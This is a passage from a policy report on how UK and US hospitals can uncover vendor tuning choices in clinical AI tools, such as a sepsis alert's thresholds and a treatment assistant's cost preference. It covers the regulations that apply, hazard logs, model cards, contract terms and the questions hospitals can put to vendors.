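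The sepsis alert would also be a medical device in the UK. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) covers voice products but applies general rules for software. It places tools that estimate a patient's probability of disease in class IIa if staff will rely on the estimate to choose care. An independent body must certify class IIa devices. The alert could be in class IIb if it is meant to monitor vital signs for changes that signal immediate danger.

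Device makers also keep a risk file, but the AI and Digital Regulations Service describes that file as mainly for manufacturers and regulators, while the hazard log is for the NHS. In its 2026 consultation, NHS England asked whether DCB0129 and DCB0160 should apply to medical devices. If it decides they should not, trusts could lose the hazard log, the more useful of the two documents, for products like the sepsis alert.

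### AI that drafts notes

NHS England issued its first guidance on ambient scribes, products that listen to a consultation and draft the notes, on April 27, 2025. The current version dates from July 29, 2026. It gives trusts a long list of questions, such as whether the product takes its summary directly from the transcript or composes new text, and whether it shows "call to action" prompts that recommend treatment. Trusts should also ask for evidence about errors and omissions, and collect their own monitoring data instead of relying on the vendor's.

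None of the listed questions covers the system prompt or the vendor's rules on what a summary may leave out. Those rules can involve value judgments. If an AI scribe tends to omit a patient's worries about side effects, the next doctor to read the notes may choose a different drug, even though the scribe made no recommendation.

The device status of scribes changed in 2026. SSLMCs, which represents family doctors, says NHS England told the health service in June 2025 that any scribe that summarises consultations needed at least class 1 device status, the lowest class. But under the MHRA's July 2026 guidance, a product that only transcribes, summarises, drafts letters or suggests codes for conditions named in the conversation is not a device, while one that suggests diagnoses or treatments is.

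In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objects that similar products could face different rules depending on how companies market them. In one of the MHRA's own examples, a scribe identical in function to an unregulated one counts as a device because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". The MHRA will not let a disclaimer keep a product out of regulation if its maker makes medical claims elsewhere. But the vendor of a scribe that is not a device does not have to supply the instructions required for devices, so a trust has to rely on DTAC, DCB0129 and its own questions.

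NHS England also keeps a register of scribe vendors, first published in January 2026. NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2026) lists what a vendor must submit to join, including its DTAC form, videos of the product, evidence of benefit in the NHS, and a document on "model accuracy and control, boundaries and bias". That document might reveal some tuning, depending on how much the vendor chooses to write. Officials check only that the submission is complete.

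NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* listed 30 vendors as of October 8, 2026. NHS organisations can view the evidence behind each entry, but the public page gives only the vendors' names. NHS England does not endorse any of the registered products and leaves all assurance to the buyer.

### The treatment assistant

The treatment assistant is a device under the MHRA's approach because it recommends treatments, but its class is less certain. The UK rules put software in class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis", and most other software in class I, where the maker needs no outside certificate. The vendor could argue for class I because the patients have already been diagnosed with diabetes, so an English trust might be buying a product that no independent body had assessed. EU law would put the same product in class IIa or above.

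DTAC and DCB0129 apply either way. The vendor could write the same hazard in two very different ways:

| | Candid entry | Vague entry |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The assistant recommends a sulfonylurea to a patient prone to low blood sugar | The assistant gives unsuitable advice |
| Cause | The raters' instructions and system prompt favour cheaper drugs when evidence is close | The language model makes an error |
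| Effect | The patient collapses from low blood sugar | The patient comes to harm |
| Control | The answer shows both drugs and their side effects, and states that cost decided the order | A clinician reviews every answer |

The candid entry would tell a trust more about the preference than any US or EU document requires. The vague entry could apply to any language model and would not prompt the trust to ask about cost. A vendor might even leave the hazard out, because both drugs are acceptable. Hazard logs work better for choices that can cause an obvious failure, such as a cap on alerts, than for a preference between two reasonable treatments.

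In England, the preference for "lower cost" would almost certainly mean lower cost to the NHS, because people who take medicine for diabetes pay no prescription charges. A trust might welcome that preference, but its clinicians would still need to know about it to advise a patient who has had dangerously low blood sugar before.

The trust also needs to know when the underlying model changes. NHS England's *Conduct a DTAC assessment* says trusts should reassess the parts of the form that an upgrade affects. For scribes, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter from NHS England and the MHRA, tells trusts to secure contract rights to audit compliance and manage changes, "including at AI model update milestones". A trust could put the same term in its contract for the treatment assistant.

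### How often trusts have the documents

Many NHS organisations lack these documents for the software they already use. In early 2025, Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 trusts and local planning bodies, and 178 of them reported 14,747 uses of digital products. Among the uses for which organisations gave information on safety documents, 17.3% had both the vendor's safety case and the organisation's own, and 70.1% had neither. At the median trust, 24.5% of products had both. Thirteen organisations had both for every product they used, and sixteen had no recorded assessment for any product.

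The survey covered all kinds of digital product, so the figures for AI alone could be better or worse. A missing record also doesn't prove that nobody assessed the product. But the researchers counted documents without judging their quality, so a safety case as vague as the second entry for the treatment assistant would still have counted.

A follow-up analysis found that one likely reason for the gaps is that trusts have too few clinical safety officers. Trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time officers on average, according to BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, and many of these officers also had other jobs. The average trust in the survey used 107 products, or roughly 80 for each full-time officer. An officer with that workload is unlikely to read every line of a hazard log, let alone ask why a vendor chose 6%. The researchers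 also say that no one routinely monitors or enforces the standards.

NHS England heard similar complaints in eleven focus groups in 2025. Participants found the checks on compliance insufficient and identified AI as a gap in the standards. *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, published by NHS England, notes that NHS England's planning framework directs NHS organisations to adopt these products "at pace". In May 2026, the example hazard logs and safety cases that would help them do so were still listed as future publications.

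The government has also taken advice from a National Commission on regulating AI in healthcare. Of the 761 responses to the commission's call for evidence, 73% disagreed that the current rules were enough to ensure safety and performance, as HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports. As with the comments on HTI-5, critics had more reason to respond. The commission's recommendations, published on September 10, 2026, include public access to safety information, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation*. If that information included hazard logs, a patient could find out about the cap on sepsis alerts without asking the hospital. Ministers have not yet committed to public access, but MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation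 of AI in Healthcare* (2026) says the government will respond separately.

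## Buying by US hospitals

An NHS trust can ask a vendor for a hazard log, which the vendor should already have written, but US hospitals have no equivalent standard document to request. After December 28, 2026, their health-record companies will also no longer have to give them the source attributes. What a hospital learns about its AI tools will then depend mostly on what it asks for before signing a contract.

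### A civil rights duty that binds only the hospital

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, as nearly all US hospitals do. The rule at 45 CFR 92.210, in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), applies this ban to patient care decision support tools. It covers any tool, "automated or non-automated", that a hospital uses to support clinical decisions, so the sepsis alert, the treatment assistant and a paper flowchart all count. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use variables or factors measuring any of the six characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools.

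Vendors have no matching duty, because companies that only sell software to hospitals do not normally receive federal assistance. McDermott Will & Emery's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools* warns that a hospital's liability is separate from the developer's, so the hospital must comply whatever the vendor has done.

HHS did not define "reasonable efforts" precisely. According to National Law Review, one factor is whether the hospital has a process for evaluating its tools, which may include asking the developer for information, reading medical journals or analysing complaints. HHS also said it would consider a hospital's size and resources. A small hospital might therefore comply by writing to the sepsis alert's vendor and keeping the letter, even if it got no useful reply.

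The rule is still in force, but it is unclear how actively HHS will enforce it. Hospitals had to comply with the duties to identify and reduce risk by May 1, 2025. Around that time, the American College of Radiology noted that HHS had removed several online compliance resources and was reorganising, which made its intentions harder to judge. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the wider regulation that dealt with gender identity. A June 2026 notice in the Federal Register lists those parts, which do not include 92.210, and confirms that the rest remains in force.

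A second change, which may matter more, came on July 23, 2026, when HHS ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI, the 1964 law against discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. Under this type of liability, a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, even if nobody intended them. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) stresses that the change is limited to Title VI, so the wording of 92.210 has not changed. But Section 1557 borrows its enforcement mechanisms from Title VI and three other laws, and HHS now seems less likely to pursue a hospital only because a tool works worse for one racial group. HHS says it will still consider statistical disparities as possible evidence of intent.

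This makes it more important for a hospital to know about the sepsis alert's 4% threshold. If the vendor defined the group by race, the software openly treats patients differently by race. HHS has also removed a provision that let funded organisations give special consideration to race to reach groups they were not serving adequately. Even if the adjustment is good medicine, it might attract an investigation, and the hospital would have to defend it. If the group is patients on dialysis, the adjustment concerns disability instead. The vendor could object that a threshold is not an input variable, because the software applies it after calculating the score, but the rule also mentions "factors".

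Section 1557 gives the hospital much less reason to ask about the 6% threshold or the cap, which apply to everyone on the ward. The treatment assistant's tendency to favor cheaper drugs would normally fall outside the rule too, because price is not a protected characteristic. Age is a possible exception, because older patients are at greater risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Consistently favoring sulfonylureas could therefore harm them more than others, though the hospital would first have to notice the tendency.

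### State laws

Several states have passed AI laws that affect health care, but most of them concern what patients learn:

| Law | Who must act | Status in early December 2026 | What a hospital learns about tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI for the public | Took effect January 1, 2026 | At most, a summary of the underlying model's training data |
| California AB 3030 | Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices | Took effect January 1, 2025 | Nothing |
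| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | Health care providers, for the notice to patients | Took effect January 1, 2026 | Nothing directly |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and users of AI in important decisions | Due to start January 1, 2027 | Probably nothing, because of its exemptions |

AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train a generative system, and it counts fine-tuning as training. However, it applies to systems for "members of the public", a phrase that excludes a hospital's medical staff. A vendor that sells the treatment assistant only for use by hospital doctors therefore doesn't seem to have to publish a summary. The developer of the underlying model may have to publish one if it also offers the model to the public, but that summary would describe data sets, not which answers the raters preferred.

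AB 3030 requires providers to label AI-written messages about a patient's clinical information and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message. The Texas act requires providers to tell patients about the use of AI in their care. It also lets the state attorney general, after a complaint, demand a description of a system's training data, performance measures and known limits, but the hospital does not receive that description.

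Ordinary consumer protection law has secured more disclosure for hospitals in Texas. In September 2024 the state attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies over the error rates it advertised for its software, which summarises patients' records. The Dallas company, which sold the software to hospitals, denied breaking the law but agreed to explain to customers how it calculated such figures, and to tell them about its training data and the product's known limits. If a vendor promised unbiased, evidence-based advice but its product had a hidden preference for cheaper drugs, a hospital that relied on the promise could make a similar complaint.

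Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) contains the most useful wording. It requires developers to give their customers a statement of intended uses, known harmful uses, categories of training data, known limitations and instructions for monitoring. Developers must also give notice of material updates within a reasonable time. The law defines these to include changes to "model parameters, default settings, or documentation" that are likely to affect the system's outputs in a way that matters for its intended use. Raising the sepsis alert's threshold from 6% to 7% would fit that definition.

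Yet the law will probably not apply to either product. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) explains that the developer and customer duties do not cover medical devices under FDA oversight, such as the sepsis alert. Many of the law's duties also do not apply to organisations covered by HIPAA (the federal health privacy law) or to their business associates, the companies that handle patient data on their behalf. The treatment assistant's vendor is almost certainly a business associate. The hospital will have to give patients a general notice about its use of such technology, and more detail if software helps decide who gets financial assistance.

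The start date could also change. The law replaced a broader 2024 act before that act took effect, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that a pending lawsuit by the AI developer xAI could delay it. The state's draft rules of October 2026 keep the January date. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complains for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that businesses have only a non-binding promise that the attorney general will at first focus on "egregious and intentional violations".

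The federal government has been trying to stop such laws. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump criticised the variety of state rules and used Colorado's 2024 act as an example. He also told the US attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). An executive order cannot cancel a state law, which takes a court ruling or an act of Congress. But the order may still have had an effect, because Skadden thinks Colorado probably narrowed its law in response to this kind of pressure.

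### The CHAI model card and Joint Commission certification

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is a network of more than 3,000 organisations, including health systems, technology startups and patient groups. It has written a template for a model card, which vendors can fill in voluntarily, and it runs a registry of AI tools. CHAI now keeps the current template in that registry. The version it published in 2025 had these fields on the points that matter here:

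| Field | Sepsis alert | Treatment assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes and outputs | A risk score or an alert; the threshold only if the vendor adds it | A treatment recommendation |
| Known risks and limitations | Should include the cap | Should include the filter that deletes the second-best drug |
| Bias mitigation | The group adjustment, perhaps in one general sentence | Nothing about cost |
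| Development data | Perhaps how the vendor identified past cases | Perhaps the origin of the ratings, but not the raters' instructions |
| Foundation models used | Not relevant | The name of the licensed language model |
| Funding source | Whoever paid for the technical work | An insurer, if it paid for that work |
| Ongoing maintenance | How the vendor monitors and updates the alert | The same, as far as the vendor knows |
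| Key metrics | Usefulness, fairness and safety, by measures the vendor selects | The same |

CHAI modelled much of the card on the source attributes, so the card has many of the same gaps. It has no field for an alert threshold, a system prompt or what the product does when two treatments are equally good. Its one clear advantage over the federal list is that vendors selling directly to hospitals can use it too. Asking for the CHAI model card is an easy first step for a hospital with few staff, and a vendor that has already completed the card for another customer has little reason to refuse.

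CHAI and the Joint Commission issued joint guidance on September 17, 2025, and its recommendations include local validation and monitoring (ASHE, *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance*). The guidance is not binding (Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*). On May 27, 2026, CHAI released eight "playbooks" that turn the guidance into practical steps, including one on managing outside suppliers (CHAI, 2026).

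The Joint Commission's voluntary certification followed a week later. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists its five areas as governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey network, announced in July that it was the first to be certified, and told patients they could ask their care team how AI might support their care. If a patient asked a nurse about the sepsis alert, the nurse could explain only as much as the vendor had told the hospital.

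Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care* suggests that certification could serve as evidence of responsible practice in a lawsuit, and that hospitals without anything comparable may face closer scrutiny. If that happens, more hospitals will have a reason to ask vendors for test results and plans for updates. But a hospital could have an AI committee, a monitoring policy and a certificate and still not know about the cap, because none of these requires the vendor to disclose it.

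### Which hospitals check their AI

Nong and colleagues, writing in *Health Affairs* in 2025, analysed a 2023 American Hospital Association survey and found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on data from their own health system, and only 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals were more likely to test if they had high operating margins, belonged to larger systems or built their own models. Of the hospitals using predictive models, 79% got them from their health-record company. These are the hospitals that had a right to the source attributes, so the repeal affects the most common way of buying predictive AI.

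ONC analysed the 2024 survey and found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, with rates of 86% among hospitals in larger systems and 37% among independent ones. Independent hospitals are therefore less exposed to badly chosen settings, but those that do buy AI probably have less help finding them. Both surveys relied on hospitals' own reports, and a hospital could answer yes after one quick accuracy check, so careful testing may be less common than reported.

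Small hospitals often have too few patients, as well as too little money, to measure reliably how well a sepsis alert works. Suppose a hospital sees 50 septic patients a year and finds that the alert caught 43 of them, or 86%. The standard error is the square root of 0.86 × 0.14 / 50, or about 4.9 percentage points, which gives a margin of error of about ten points either way. If the vendor raised the threshold and the alert began to catch only 82%, the hospital could not distinguish the drop from chance. A hospital group with 1,000 septic patients a year would have a margin of about two points and a fair chance of noticing. Small hospitals therefore depend more on the vendor's figures and notice of changes, or on pooling their results with other hospitals.

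### What a contract can require

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) places vendor evaluation before contract negotiation. That order makes sense because a hospital has the most influence while it can still choose another product. Once its staff have learned to use the software, it has much less influence until the contract comes up for renewal.

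CHCANYS, which represents community health centres in New York State, lists small compliance teams and limited power to negotiate vendor contracts among its members' problems. Such a centre is unlikely to get a standard contract changed, but it may be able to get the answers the vendor has already given to a large hospital group, because sending an existing document takes the vendor almost no effort. Hospitals can also negotiate through a shared purchasing organisation.

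The vendor's answers need to be part of the contract. Many software contracts state that the signed document is the whole agreement, which can make it hard to rely on anything the sales team said or wrote earlier. If the vendor stated in an email that "no cap applies", the hospital should attach the email to the contract and have the vendor promise that it is accurate. The hospital could then seek a remedy if the statement is false.

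Confidentiality clauses need as much attention, because ONC's limits on gag clauses protect users of certified software but may not help a hospital that buys the sepsis alert directly from its vendor. A reasonable clause would protect the vendor's trade secrets and still let the hospital discuss the product's performance and safety with patients, regulators and other hospitals. Small hospitals also need that freedom to pool their results.

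To cover updates, a hospital could copy Colorado's definition into its contract, even though the law itself probably doesn't apply. The contract could also set a notice period, require the vendor to disclose the old and new values of any threshold or cap, and let the hospital stay on the old version while it tests the new one. The treatment assistant's vendor may be unable to promise this for a model it doesn't control, but it can promise to pass on any notice it receives and to report if the model's answers to its regular test cases change.

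An audit right can let a hospital test the product on its own data without visiting the vendor's offices. Federal agencies can already secure this right, and a private hospital can ask for it too. For the sepsis alert, the hospital can ask for the scores as well as the alerts. For the treatment assistant, it would need permission to submit hundreds of test cases, which a vendor's standard terms may forbid as automated use. The hospital should also be able to end the contract without a penalty if a test shows that the product does not match its description.

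Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to keep their own record of the alerts staff overrode, the outputs they reversed and how long each review took. A hospital can do this without the vendor's help if the contract lets it export the data. The record would not explain why the sepsis alert went quiet at nine in the evening, but it might show that this happened often.

Some hospitals may prefer not to ask about the cap. Their lawyers may point out that a hospital that knew about it and kept using the product could look worse in a lawsuit than one that never knew. This argument is weaker than it seems, because Section 1557 requires reasonable efforts to look for at least some problems, and a court might ask why the hospital bought software for a life-threatening condition without finding out when it would not alert.

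### Questions for the two vendors

A hospital considering these two products could add the questions below to the 31 source attributes. The first four are for the vendor of the sepsis alert, and the rest are for the vendor of the treatment assistant.

| Question | What it should expose | Could the vendor fairly decline? |
|---|---|---|
| At what score does the alert fire for each group of patients, and why did you choose those scores? | The 6% and 4% thresholds | No |
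| What can stop an alert after a patient's score is high enough? | The cap of twenty alerts | No |
| Per 1,000 patients, how many septic patients did the product catch and miss, and how many false alarms did it send, with every setting switched on? | The trade-off on a real ward | No, but it may have to admit that it hasn't tested this |
| How did you decide which past patients had sepsis? | The outcome that the model learned to predict | Only the exact codes and rules, and it could share those in confidence |
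| When two treatments are both reasonable, what decides which comes first, and whose costs count? | The preference for cheaper drugs | No |
| Which parts of the system prompt, the raters' instructions and the filters affect the choice of treatment? | Where the preference comes from | It can refuse to hand over full copies |
| Who pays you, or will pay you, if prescribing changes? | An insurer's share of the savings | The amounts, but not the names |
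| Which language model do you use, how did its developer train it, and what happens when it changes? | Preferences that came with the model, and the risk of sudden changes | It may not know how the developer trained it |

A vendor can reasonably refuse to hand over a model's parameters, because a competitor could use them to copy the product and a hospital could learn little from reading them. The vendor also has to protect the patients whose records it used for training. The full system prompt is just as easy to copy, but the vendor could let two or three hospital staff read it on a screen under a confidentiality agreement, or quote only the sentences that concern treatment choice. A hospital that accepts only the quoted sentences has to trust the vendor to select the right ones, so it should ask the vendor to confirm in writing that no other instruction affects the ranking.

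A vendor can reasonably answer "We don't know" to questions about the underlying model's training, but not to questions about anything the vendor chose itself. If the vendor says it has never counted missed patients with the cap switched on, the hospital learns that nobody has checked whether the cap is safe, and it can ask the vendor to run that test on the hospital's own records before the system goes live.

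Vague answers are harder to deal with than refusals. The treatment assistant's vendor might reply that the product "follows current evidence", but evidence supports both the SGLT2 inhibitor and the sulfonylurea. The hospital could ask for a demonstration using the case of the patient whose blood sugar is still too high on metformin. A doctor would enter the case ten times as it stands and ten times with a added sentence saying that cost does not matter to anyone involved. If the SGLT2 inhibitor moved to the top only in the second set, cost had been deciding the order. If the sulfonylurea stayed first every time, the assistant might be ranking it first for medical reasons, or its system prompt might be overriding the doctor's statement about cost. The vendor should be able to explain which.
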